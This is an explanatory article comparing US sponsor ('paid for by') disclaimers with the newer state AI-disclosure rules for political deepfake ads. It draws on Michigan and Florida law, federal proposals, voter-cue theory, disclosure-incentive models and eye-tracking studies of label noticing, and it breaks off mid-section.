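# Political ad disclaimers and AI disclosure rules: what the research on "paid for by" notices predicts

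## What sponsor disclaimers and AI disclaimers require

A political ad disclaimer is a notice, shown or spoken in the ad itself, that gives the audience information about the ad. American law has two kinds. A sponsor disclaimer names whoever paid for or approved the ad, usually in the words "paid for by", and federal law has required one since the 1970s. An AI disclaimer is a notice that artificial intelligence made or altered some of the ad. States began to require AI disclaimers only recently, mostly from 2024 on, out of concern about political deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made video, images or audio of real people saying or doing things they never said or did. Disclaimers are one part of a wider duty of disclosure, which sponsors may also have to meet through public archives and reports to regulators.

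Researchers have had decades to test whether voters notice, understand and use sponsor disclaimers, but much less time to study AI disclaimers. Policy analysts often treat the new notice as an extension of the old one. In late 2024, for example, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, described AI disclosure as a familiar idea because campaigns already had to put disclaimers in their ads. How well the older research predicts the effects of AI disclaimers depends on how similar the two rules are.

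### Sponsor disclaimers

In 1976, Congress added a disclaimer requirement to the Federal Election Campaign Act, the 1971 law that governs money in federal elections. Sponsors of ads that openly urged a vote for or against a candidate had to state who had paid and whether a candidate had authorised the ad. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rule.

The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, often called McCain–Feingold, added the "stand by your ad" provision, which required candidates to say in their own voices that they approved each of their campaigns' radio and television ads. Supporters hoped candidates would run fewer vicious ads if they had to approve them publicly, so the provision was meant to change candidates' conduct as much as to inform viewers.

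According to *Advertising and disclaimers*, the FEC's guide to the current rules, the wording of a disclaimer depends on who paid for the ad and whether a candidate authorised it. A campaign that pays for its own ad writes something like "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee." An outside group (an organisation that buys election ads but is neither a candidate's campaign nor a party) must give its full name and either a street address, telephone number or website, and state that the ad is "not authorized by any candidate or candidate's committee". The group does not have to name its donors in the ad, so it can comply under a name viewers don't recognise.

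Every notice must be "clear and conspicuous", and the FEC has turned that phrase into numbers for most media:

- In print, the notice sits in a box of its own. Black 12-point type on white is always good enough for anything up to poster size.
- On television, the written notice appears at the end for at least four seconds and fills at least 4% of the picture's height. A candidate who approves the ad must also say so, either in a full-screen view or in a voiceover beside an image at least 80% of the screen's height. For an outside group, a representative states aloud that the group "is responsible for the content of this advertising".
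- Online, the viewer must be able to see the notice without clicking anything, and in a video it stays up for at least four seconds. If the full text would take more than a quarter of the ad, the sponsor may shorten it to a payer's name and put the rest one click away.

Pens, bumper stickers and skywriting are exempt.

The FEC's detailed internet rules took effect only in 2023, but Facebook began requiring disclaimers in May 2018, after Russian operatives were found to have bought ads on the platform around the 2016 election. American political advertisers had to confirm their identity and location and run a "Paid for by" label at the top of each ad, and Facebook put the ads in a public archive. This company policy also covered ads about political issues that never mentioned a candidate, which federal rules mostly don't cover.

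### AI disclaimers in the states

California and Texas passed the first laws on election deepfakes in 2019. By November 2024, 20 states had such laws, according to the R Street Institute. Fifteen of the laws were passed that year, and 18 of the 20 relied on disclosure. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 28 states in January 2026. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 in June 2026. Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even when labeled.

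No later count is better than that one. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) still gave 31 on election day, 3 November, but the number came from a July newspaper story. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) gave 29 in August.

Sources agree more on the total than on the split between disclosure laws and bans. *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, also counts 31 but lists four outright bans, adding Oregon. Two law firms classify Mississippi differently. Petro and Bartlett's *AI in Political Advertising* puts it among the states with broad prohibitions, while Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) uses it as an example of a disclaimer law. A likely reason is that some statutes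 ban an ad unless it carries a label, so they can reasonably be classified either way.

The disclosure laws also differ in when they apply and what they require. MultiState found that most of the laws with a time limit cover the 90 days before an election, though Texas's covers 30. Colorado requires sponsors to include a visible notice and to write the disclosure into the file's metadata, along with the name of the AI tool and the date and time of creation. Courts have blocked some of these laws in California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds.

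### Michigan and Florida compared

Michigan has two rules, both in force since February 2024. The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* contains a general rule for paid election ads, and the *Michigan Election Law* contains a deepfake rule for deceptive material close to an election. Florida has one rule, in the Florida Senate's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2024).

| | Michigan, general rule | Michigan, deepfake rule | Florida |
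|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The ad "was generated in whole or substantially by artificial intelligence" | The media "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct that never happened | "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Trigger | Any paid election ad with an image, audio or video that AI wholly or substantially made | AI-made media that would fool a reasonable viewer, within 90 days of an election, from someone who knows it is false and means to harm a candidate and deceive voters | AI content that seems to show a real person doing something that never happened, made to injure a candidate or deceive about a ballot issue |
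| Who bears the duty | Whoever creates, first publishes or first distributes the ad | Whoever distributes the media or agrees to | Whoever the ad's sponsor disclaimer names as paying for, sponsoring or approving it |
| Format in video | Text for 4 seconds and speech for 3 | Text throughout | Text throughout, at least 4% of picture height, and speech for 3 seconds |
| Exemptions | Satire and parody, news coverage, stations paid to run ads, platforms with a written policy, some regulated companies | No separate list | No separate list |
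| Penalty | Civil fine up to $250, then up to $1,000 | Up to 90 days in jail or $500, or both; for a repeat within five years, up to five years or $1,000, or both | First-degree misdemeanor, plus any civil penalty |

Several format requirements in state AI disclaimer rules match the federal sponsor rules, including Michigan's four-second display time and Florida's text height of 4% of picture height. The drafters seem to have started from the sponsor disclaimer and changed the wording.

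Florida's notice discloses only that AI was used. Before the bill became law, Amy Keith of the advocacy group Common Cause Florida objected in comments to Orlando Weekly that the notice would not tell anyone that the content was false or manipulated. Michigan's general notice has the same gap. It can also overstate the use of AI, because a single AI-made image requires the sponsor to state that the ad was AI-made "in whole or substantially", even if most of it is genuine. Only Michigan's deepfake notice states that the depicted event did not occur.

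A campaign can use both of Michigan's AI disclaimers at once. Hermani (2026), in the Bridge Michigan news report *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*, describes a June 2026 ad by Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor. It showed him driving a tractor towards the state's Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, who had fallen. At the end, an AI-generated version of the state attorney general said that AI had made the video and that the events shown had not happened.

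State AI disclosure laws differ even more in which ads need a label than in what the label must say. Michigan requires a label on an AI-made factory or crowd scene at any time of year, whatever the sponsor's intent, while Florida requires none because the scene doesn't show a real person doing something that didn't happen. Florida's intent test will exclude very few ads if courts read "injure" to cover any damage to a candidate, since nearly every attack ad aims to do that.

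Florida also holds the person identified as payer or sponsor in an ad's other disclaimers liable for a missing AI notice. If an ad has no sponsor disclaimer, or a misleading one, the state may have trouble finding anyone to charge.

Of the exemptions, Michigan's for satire is the most likely to matter. The Nevada Broadcasters Association's *Michigan Becomes the Fifth State to Require Disclosure* predicted that sponsors would argue that many ordinary political ads are satire. Broadcasters have their own reason to want an exemption. Petro and Bartlett explain that federal law forbids stations to censor ads bought by a candidate's campaign, so a station cannot refuse one for lacking a label. This rule does not cover ads from outside groups.

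Michigan's remedies are small and slow. A candidate can sue under the deepfake rule, but the statute bars preliminary injunctions, the quick court orders that stop conduct while a case is pending. Any order must therefore wait for a full case, and will often come after the vote. In Florida, anyone may complain to the state elections commission, which must offer an expedited hearing.

### The federal proposals

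Two federal agencies took up AI in political ads in 2023 and 2024, and neither adopted a disclaimer requirement.

In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the FEC for a rule that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content. Fifty-two members of Congress supported the idea and also asked for disclaimers on AI-made ads, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). In September 2024 the commissioners decided against writing new rules. They instead adopted a statement that the ban is "technology neutral" and applies to AI as it does to forged signatures (FEC, *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

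That ban applies only to candidates and their agents who pose as an opponent in a damaging way, and to anyone who poses as a candidate or party to raise money. It doesn't seem to cover an outside group that fabricates a clip of a candidate without asking for donations, and it doesn't require a label.

The FEC has also been able to enforce very little. It needs four members to approve enforcement actions and has had only two for most of the time since it lost its quorum in April 2025. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote on two nominees on the evening of 7 December 2026, and Greenwood expected it to confirm them.

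The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and television, proposed going further but did not adopt a rule. Its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, put forward the proposal in May 2024, and the commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines that summer to seek comment on it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the plan would have required stations to ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would have had to announce this just before or during the ad and record it in its political file, a public log of political ad sales.

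The proposed announcement was that "the following message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, supported the plan but thought the sentence too vague. In its *Comment on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024), EPIC argued that an ad with an AI-written jingle would carry the same notice as one with a deepfake of an opponent. It also argued that an advertiser could exploit the notice by pairing a true but damaging clip with some unobtrusive AI content so that viewers doubted the clip. EPIC wanted stations to announce what the AI had made, such as a depiction of a candidate.

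Brendan Carr, one of the two dissenters, called the plan a last-minute change, sought by the Democratic National Committee, to the rules on political speech (Carr, 2024, *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*). Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's chairman, objected that only the FEC had the authority to require such notices.

Carr now chairs the FCC, and no rule has followed. In September 2026 there were still no federal rules on AI in elections, according to Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington (*What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*). The pressure may now be toward looser rules. The trade blog Media Confidential (2025) reported that a December 2025 presidential order told Carr to evaluate a federal standard that could override state AI disclosure rules. In October 2026 the commission was considering a request to loosen its limits on political robocalls, including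 calls with AI voices, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

### Who is speaking and how the ad was made

A sponsor disclaimer identifies who is speaking, while an AI disclaimer describes how the ad was made. The two notices give viewers different information even when they share a typeface, duration and position on screen.

Viewers who learn that a drug company or a rival campaign paid for an ad can apply what they already think of that payer. A 1975 FCC order on sponsorship, quoted by EPIC, described this principle as the audience's right to know "by whom it is being persuaded". An AI disclaimer doesn't identify an interest that viewers can weigh. They do not learn from it whether the accusation is true, who gains from it or, under Florida's wording, whether the scene took place. In 2023 the Republican National Committee ran an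 ad attacking President Biden with imagined future scenes, accurately labeled as entirely AI-generated imagery, but the label did not affect the ad's argument. A false accusation made over genuine footage needs no AI disclaimer.

So the older findings on whether people see four seconds of small text should also apply to AI disclaimers, but research on how people respond to a sponsor's name is a much less certain guide to how they will respond to a statement about AI use.

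### Five steps at which a disclaimer can fail

For either kind of disclaimer to help a voter, the rule must cover the ad, the sponsor must comply, and the viewer must notice the disclaimer, understand it and use it. Each step applies only to the viewings that passed the one before, so the success rates multiply. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, the disclaimer would help in about a third of viewings (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The overall rate cannot exceed that of the weakest step, so if only one viewer in ten notices the text, better wording can help at most one viewer in ten.

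AI disclosure rules have more gaps than the count of 31 states suggests. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reported that AI-made ads ran in the 2026 races in both states, neither of which requires AI disclosure. Louisiana's 2026 law leaves out candidates for federal office. Michigan's general rule names federal candidates, but the state's Department of State told Bridge Michigan that it was not applying the rule to them because the wider campaign finance act excludes them from its definition of a candidate. The Elias Law Group, which advises Democratic campaigns, had already warned that federal election law might override Michigan's rules for federal races. Sponsor disclaimers have far fewer gaps because the federal rule applies in every state.

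Compliance depends on the odds of getting caught and the size of the penalty. The fine for a first offence under Michigan's general rule is at most $250. By July 2026, more than two years after the rule took effect, the state had received one complaint about a missing AI notice. It concerned an ad that appeared to place footage of Bridget Brink, a Democratic congressional candidate, on a folder on President Trump's desk. The group behind the ad denied using AI. Disputes over sponsor disclaimers are not closely comparable, because a payment leaves a record that an investigator can look up, while the use of an AI tool may leave none.

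Format rules can help viewers notice a disclaimer but can't guarantee that they will. A written sponsor notice on television competes for attention with everything else on the screen during the ad's last four seconds. Florida's AI notice stays up for the whole ad, which gives viewers more chances to see it but also more time to tune it out.

A viewer who reads every word of a disclaimer may still not understand it. The usual obstacle is an unfamiliar name in a sponsor disclaimer and a phrase such as "in whole or in part" in an AI disclaimer. That phrase could describe either a retouched background or an invented confession.

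Use is the hardest step to observe. A voter uses a sponsor disclaimer when she trusts the ad more or less because of who paid for it. To use an AI disclaimer, she has to stop treating the pictured event as evidence without also doubting the ad's true claims.

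## Theory: what a label can tell a voter

There are three main theories of how a disclaimer could help. A poorly informed voter may use the sponsor's name to work out what a well-informed voter already knows. The notice may make a voter realise that someone is trying to persuade her, and resist. Or sponsors may behave better because they have to put their names to their ads, even if few viewers read the notice. These theories come from work on ordinary elections and advertising, and they fit AI disclaimers less well.

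### Source cues

In 1988 Californians voted on five competing ballot measures about insurance reform. The measures totaled more than 26,000 words, and the rival interests spent over $80 million campaigning on them. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed voters, recorded whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each measure, and compared those who knew a lot about the measures with those who knew little.

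Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters who knew it. The two groups differed by at most 2.5 percentage points on any measure, while poorly informed voters who didn't know the industry's position differed from the well-informed voters by 8 to 49 points. Lupia's knowledge scale makes this result look somewhat stronger than it is, because it gave people credit for some questions they had left blank. Without that credit, the gap from well-informed voters is 3 to 8 points for poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position and 11 to 36 points for those who didn't.

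The industry's position worked here as a source cue, meaning information about who supports or pays for something that voters use in place of detailed knowledge. Kang (2003), in *Democratizing Direct Democracy*, compares such cues to brand names and argues that the average voter may learn more about a measure from Ralph Nader's opinion of it than from the policy details. Kang also thought ordinary disclosure was not enough, since busy voters won't look for it, and wanted the government to publicise the cues prominently. A sponsor disclaimer at least shows viewers the payer's name.

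A sponsor's name helps a voter only under certain conditions. In *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia (2004) models a speaker, who may be lying, telling an uncertain voter that one option is better. Unless something else keeps the speaker honest, the voter has reason to follow the advice only if she thinks the speaker probably shares her interests and may know something she doesn't. For her to choose well, those beliefs must also be correct. A penalty for lying, or a good chance that someone will check the claim, can make up for a lack of shared interests.

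Van Gils, Müller and Prüfer (2026) come close to testing this directly in *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness*. In their laboratory game in Vienna, a sender who knew the true state of the world sent messages to three voters, two from a majority group and one from a minority. The sender shared one group's interests and was free to lie. In the versions where voters learned which group that was, majority voters' trust in a sender who shared their interests rose from 74% to 91%, and their trust in an opposed sender fell from 77% to 42%. Majority voters also earned about 14% more. Minority voters' average gain was smaller and statistically uncertain.

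This is good evidence that people can use a source cue, but only under nearly ideal conditions. Every voter in the game saw the sender's true interest and understood what it meant, and a "paid for by" notice with an unfamiliar committee name guarantees neither.

Lupia's result may not show that cues help people vote for the policies they prefer. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, interviewed 1,002 San Diego voters leaving the polls in November 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Like Lupia, they found that voters who knew a cue (that the utilities opposed the measure) voted much like voters who knew the basic facts. But neither group's votes matched their own stated policy preferences any better than the votes of people who knew neither. This was one measure in one city,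 and 72% of the sample had college degrees, so the "uninformed" voters may have known more than the survey measured.

An AI disclaimer is a poor source cue. It names nobody, so a voter in Lupia's model learns nothing directly from it about whether she and the sponsor share interests. It could help her indirectly if sponsors who use AI were less honest than others, but once campaigns of every kind use AI, she will often be wrong to infer dishonesty from the label.

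An AI notice is closer to verification in Lupia's model. If a notice states that the pictured event never happened, the viewer can discard false evidence without knowing anything about the sponsor. She also has good reason to believe the notice, because sponsors rarely gain by admitting that they invented a scene. Of the state notices compared above, only Michigan's deepfake notice states that the event never happened.

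### Recognising a persuasion attempt

Consumer research offers a different mechanism. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) argues that people learn what persuaders want and how they try to get it, and use that knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics combined with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them.

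In the model, as *An Examination of Mediation* describes it, consumers try to cope with a persuasion attempt in a way that fits their own goals. A voter who already likes a candidate may be happy to let that candidate's ad persuade her. Researchers who study disclosure often read the model more narrowly, to mean that a notice triggers resistance because the viewer sees "sponsored", recognises the pitch and discounts it.

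A disclaimer should therefore matter most when viewers don't realise they are seeing an ad and have some reason to distrust the sponsor. An influencer's paid post that reads like a personal opinion fits this description. A television attack ad mostly doesn't, because viewers know it is an ad before the notice appears.

Viewers may learn about a tactic from an AI disclaimer, but not that someone wants to persuade them. For example, a woman who had taken a video of a politician stumbling as proof of frailty could conclude that the politician's opponents had made it up. This part of the model also applies to AI disclaimers, provided that they appear mainly on deceptive material.

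Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish process labels, which describe how content was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. They point out that proposals for process labels often cover all AI-generated media, harmless or not, and that people tend to judge credibility by such labels anyway. Platforms that require disclosure typically have narrower rules, which cover realistic material and exempt minor edits, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platform rules. OnlyFans and Pixabay, however, require disclosure of all AI-generated content.

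How much a viewer can infer from an AI label depends on how many uses of AI the rule covers. Suppose that of 100 ads, 4 contain political deepfakes and 36 use AI harmlessly, for example to make a background or a jingle. If all 40 carry the same label, a labelled ad has a 10% chance of containing a deepfake, compared with 4% for ads in general. A viewer who assumes that every labelled ad is deceptive would then be wrong 90% of the time, whereas she would always be right if only the four deepfakes were labelled.

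Whether people resist labelled AI content seems to depend on the material. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels reduced belief in misleading images, but *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels did not make written policy messages less persuasive.

### Changing what sponsors do

A disclaimer could also change what the sponsor does. A group that would be embarrassed to be named may tone down its ad or not run it. This can happen even if viewers miss the notice, because journalists and rival campaigns can draw attention to the sponsor. Congress relied on this idea when it required candidates to say aloud that they approved their ads.

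Van Gils and colleagues' experiment offers only weak support. Disclosure raised the truthfulness of minority senders towards majority voters, whose interests they opposed, by 23 points, from 42%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Majority senders became no more truthful towards the minority voter. The only statistically clear change was that minority senders became more truthful towards the minority voter, whose interests they shared. They had less reason to mislead an ally who could now recognise them. The players were anonymous and met new partners every round, so they had no reputation to lose. Real campaigns do, and might respond more strongly. Disclosure might also make campaigns less honest. Van Gils and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which it had this effect on some senders, possibly because they felt that having disclosed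 gave them licence to mislead.

For AI disclaimers the cost comes from the label itself, if audiences value labelled content less. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform that requires creators to label AI content and catches some of those who don't. Their creators can avoid AI, use it and disclose it, or use it and conceal it. Leaving out production costs and the platform's commission, the comparison between disclosing and concealing is:

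- Disclose: *fv*
- Conceal: *β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*

Here *v* is the value of the content without a label, *f* is the fraction of that value left once viewers know AI made it, *β* is the chance of detection, *k* is a further discount for having hidden it, and *p* is the penalty. Disclosing always reduces the content's value by the factor *f*, while concealing does so only if the AI use is detected.

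Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with a detection rate of *β* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8. If *v* = 1 and there is no penalty, a creator does better by labeling honestly only if *f* is above about 0.77, meaning the label removes less than 23% of the content's value. Wu and colleagues consider only detection rates above one half. For political ads, even 10% may be too high, given how rarely anyone has complained under Michigan's rule. At 10%, a sponsor would label honestly only if the label reduced the ad's value by less than about 2%.

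Penalties can close the gap, but they have to be large. Suppose a label reduces an ad's value by a fifth and the chance of detection is 10%. Sponsors then do better by labelling honestly only if the penalty is at least 1.64 times the ad's full value. Michigan's $250 fine for a first offence would be enough for an ad worth up to about $150 to its sponsor.

A deceptive deepfake, such as a fabricated confession, is worth very little once viewers know that AI made it, so *f* is close to zero and the sponsor will never choose to disclose. The sponsor will realistically either hide the fabrication or run a conventional ad. Suppose an undetected deepfake is worth 1.5 times as much as the conventional ad. With no fine, hiding it has an expected value of 0.6 at a 60% detection rate and 1.35 at a 10% rate, compared with 1 for the conventional ad. Whether the duty deters the worst ads therefore depends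 almost entirely on how likely they are to be caught.

Wu and colleagues also find that when AI content is moderately valuable, creators' responses to a disclosure duty depend on how much their audience dislikes AI content. Those with the most averse audiences stop using AI, so the duty does change behaviour. Those in the middle conceal their use of AI, and those whose audiences mind least disclose it, so labels end up on the content where they make the least difference.

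Wu and colleagues' model may not carry over to election rules, because its platform sets the penalty to maximise its own revenue and drops it to zero once AI content is good enough. A state trying to protect an election would have no reason to do that.

### The implied authenticity problem

Wu and colleagues assume that viewers take unlabelled content at face value and learn nothing from the missing label. Real viewers may learn something from it, or think they do. They may infer that an ad without an AI disclaimer must be real, an inference called implied authenticity.

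How good that inference is depends on how many sponsors obey the rule. Let *b* be the share of ads that contain political deepfakes and *c* the share of those that carry a label, and assume for now that no other ad carries one. The unlabelled ads then consist of the unlabelled deepfakes, *b*(1 − *c*), and all the genuine ads, 1 − *b*. The chance that an unlabelled ad contains a deepfake is

*b*(1 − *c*) / (*b*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *b*).

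With 1,000 ads and *b* = 0.2, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and surely far too high for most elections, the numbers are:

| Share of deepfakes labelled (*c*) | Unlabelled deepfakes | All unlabelled ads | Chance that an unlabelled ad contains a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 140 | 940 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 880 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 820 | 2% |

Under these assumptions, a missing label should always reassure a viewer somewhat. If three deepfakes in ten carry a label (*c* = 0.3), a missing label should lower her suspicion from 20% to 15%. A viewer who overestimates compliance will be too reassured. If she assumes that nine in ten carry a label, she will put the risk at 2%, and if she assumes that the law works perfectly, she will put it at zero. In either case, the law may have made her less wary of the ad than she should be.

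The mistake matters less when deepfakes are rare. At *b* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.3, only about 1.4% of unlabelled ads contain one, so trusting an unlabelled ad is usually safe. But the viewer cannot observe *b* or *c*. Researchers can more easily measure the labelling rate, which is the share of all ads containing AI-made material that carry an AI disclaimer. That rate will exceed *c* if deepfake makers are less likely than other users of AI to label their ads.

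A disclosure rule with poor compliance could leave voters worse off than no rule, but only if it made them trust unlabelled ads considerably more. Suppose a share *c* of deepfakes are labelled and nobody believes those. The rule then does net harm only if belief in the unlabelled ones grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *c*). At *c* = 0.3 the factor is 1.43, so if viewers would have believed half of the deepfakes without a rule, they would have to believe more than 71% of the unlabelled ones with it. At *c* = 0.9 belief would have to grow more than tenfold. Some of the extra trust would also go to genuine ads that deserve it.

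The idea has a precedent in fact-checking. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that warnings on some false headlines made people rate the headlines without warnings as more accurate. Early evidence on AI labels is divided. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, while *It Works When It Works* reports only limited evidence of this. Van Gils and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this effect, because each version of their game showed either every sender's interest or none, so no voter had to decide what a missing notice meant.

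A missing AI disclaimer doesn't tell voters whether a video is genuine, because the sponsor of a genuine video has nothing to disclose and is as silent as one hiding a deepfake. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises a classic argument by the economists Grossman and Milgrom, in which companies that can prove the quality of their products will do so, and rational customers assume the worst about any company that stays silent. Applied to political ads, this would imply that voters should distrust unlabelled ones. But the argument depends on the honest party having good news it can prove, and an AI disclaimer is mostly bad news.

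Grossman and Milgrom's logic would apply if sponsors could prove that footage was genuine, for instance with provenance metadata, machine-readable data that records how a file was made or edited. Pennycook and colleagues' work suggests that a positive label could help. According to MIT News, adding "Verified" tags to true stories eliminated the implied truth effect.

### When honest sponsors pay

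The formula changes once labels also appear on harmless uses of AI, as they do under a broad rule. If a fraction *h* of the ads without deepfakes carry a label, the chance that an unlabelled ad contains a deepfake becomes

*b*(1 − *c*) / (*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *h*)).

When *h* equals *c*, this is *b*, and the viewer learns nothing about whether the ad is a deepfake from the label or its absence. When *h* is larger than *c*, a labeled ad is less likely to be a deepfake than an unlabeled one.

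If honest sponsors label their ads and dishonest ones don't, labelled ads can be less likely to contain deepfakes than unlabelled ones. Take the same 1,000 ads, 200 of which contain deepfakes. Suppose 20 of the deepfake ads (10%) carry a label, and so do 240 of the other 800 (30%), whose sponsors used AI for crowd scenes or retouching and followed the law. Deepfakes then appear in 20 of the 260 labelled ads, or 8%, and in 180 of the 740 unlabelled ads, or 24%. A viewer who distrusts labelled ads and trusts the rest would distrust 240 ads from honest sponsors and trust 180 that contain deepfakes.

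A campaign that loses credibility by labelling an AI-made factory scene, while its opponent loses nothing by hiding a fabricated speech, has a reason to stop labelling, or to stop using AI where it does no harm. If it stops labelling, the next viewer learns even less. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how creators credit AI in social media posts, warns that creators who expect to be judged and to lose trust may be less likely to disclose accurately. It also describes how someone could earn trust by admitting to removing a small object from an image while concealing that AI generated the whole image. A sponsor could do much the same under any rule that lets it choose how to describe its use of AI.

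Some supporters of labelling might accept these drawbacks because a penalty on every use of AI would at least discourage AI in campaigns. That goal is coherent, but it is different from helping voters spot deception, and the penalty would still fall mostly on the sponsors who comply.

A narrower rule is the more direct remedy. If the rule covers only realistic depictions of things that never happened, *h* falls towards zero and a label becomes a reliable warning again. However, narrowing the rule does not raise *c*. The sponsors it still covers have the most to lose from a label, and how many of them comply will depend on detection and penalties.

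## Eye-tracking and recall studies: who notices and understands a label

Even when an ad has a disclaimer, viewers still have to notice and understand it. Researchers have tested both steps mainly with sponsor notices on social media posts and online videos. Most people in these experiments missed small notices. Making notices more conspicuous often helped, but many people who noticed a label learned little from it.

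### Looking, recalling and understanding

An eye tracker uses infrared light to work out where on a screen a person is looking, dozens or hundreds of times a second. Researchers mark off one part of the picture, such as the line with the payer's name, and count a fixation whenever the person's gaze rests there. Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible transparency*, counted any rest of at least 80 milliseconds. Researchers also record how soon the person first looked at the marked area and the total time spent looking at it, known as dwell time.

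A fixation is good evidence that someone saw a notice but weaker evidence that they read it, because people can look at a line while thinking about something else. People may also notice a coloured frame in their peripheral vision without looking straight at it, so fixation data can miss some people who saw the notice.

Recall, or what people can report afterwards, depends on how researchers ask, and people misremember. *Shielding citizens?* (2024), by Tom Dobber and three co-authors, reports an experiment in which 34 people who had seen no notice said they had seen one. They made up about a quarter of the comparison group, if the experiment's ten groups were of similar size.

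Understanding a label means knowing who paid for the ad and what the payer wants. A viewer may look at the words "paid for by", remember later that the post was an ad, and still not know who paid for it.

### Facebook's "paid for by" notice

Binford, Wojdynski and colleagues (2021) studied the "paid for by" notice that Facebook introduced in 2018. They divided 120 people among three versions, tracked their eyes and tested whether they could identify the sponsor. People looked at the notice, but it did not help them understand who had paid. According to Jost and colleagues, the versions paired "paid for" with either a candidate's campaign or an invented group, and which of these was named made no difference to whether people recognised the post as an ad.

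Jost and colleagues' own eye-tracking results were worse. In their study, 177 students in Germany scrolled through an invented Facebook feed of seven posts, one of them an ad from a German political party. The students spent about 90 seconds on the feed and 14 on the ad. One group saw Facebook's older notice, "Sponsored". A second saw its replacement, which added "paid for by" and the party's name. A third saw the researchers' design, which put the longer wording in a blue frame around the whole post.

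| | "Sponsored" | "Sponsored – paid for by [party]" | Longer wording in a blue frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 103 | 39 | 35 |
| Looked at the notice | 35.9% | 41% | 42.9% |
| Average time on the notice, including people who never looked | 0.44 s | 0.63 s | 0.53 s |
| Correctly recalled one sponsored post | 9.7% | 17.9% | 48.6% |
| Correctly recalled one sponsored post, among people who looked | 5% | 19% | 73% |

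Most people never looked at the notice, whichever version they saw. The gap between the blue frame and Facebook's newer notice was less than one person in a group of 35, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Comparisons with the "Sponsored" notice are also less reliable than the rest, because Jost and colleagues tested it in February 2019 and the other two in November and December of that year, on different students.

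The frame did help people remember. Nearly half of the people who saw it answered correctly that one post in the feed was sponsored, compared with 18% of those who saw the same words in Facebook's own layout. They also rated the post as more like an ad, at 3.9 on a five-point scale compared with 3.1. They did not find it clearly more intrusive, which weakens one argument a platform might make against conspicuous notices.

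The percentages work out to 34 of the 177 people giving the right answer, only 16 of whom had looked at the notice. The other 18 may have caught the label at the edge of their vision, worked out from the content that a party had paid for the post, or guessed the right answer, "one", from four options. Recall scores can therefore overstate how many people read a label. They can also understate it, since only five of the 53 people who looked at one of Facebook's own notices gave the right answer.

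Binford's team and Jost's disagree less than they seem to about whether people look at all. In Jost's study, 59% of participants never looked at Facebook's newer notice, but the rest looked for about a second and a half each, which brought the average to 0.63 seconds. Researchers could fairly reach opposite conclusions about whether people look at the notice, depending on whether they compared average viewing times or counted how many people looked.

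The setting probably matters too. *Blending in or standing out?* (2025), an eye-tracking study of Instagram, lists Binford's experiment among earlier work that showed ads in isolation rather than in a continuous feed. People shown a single post have little else to look at. Jost's participants had six other posts to look at, so Jost's figures are the better guide to ordinary browsing.

### Design, position and scrolling past

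Several experiments suggest that notices work better when they stand out from the platform's usual layout. *To see, or not to see?* (Jansen, 2024) tested targeting notices, which tell viewers that an advertiser used personal data to choose who sees an ad. In an online experiment, 450 German Instagram users saw a political ad that matched their views on climate rules. Half saw only Instagram's standard "Sponsored" label. The other half also saw a larger notice that gave their age, gender and online behaviour as the reasons for the targeting. This notice was highlighted in red and modelled on Instagram's misinformation warnings from the COVID-19 pandemic.

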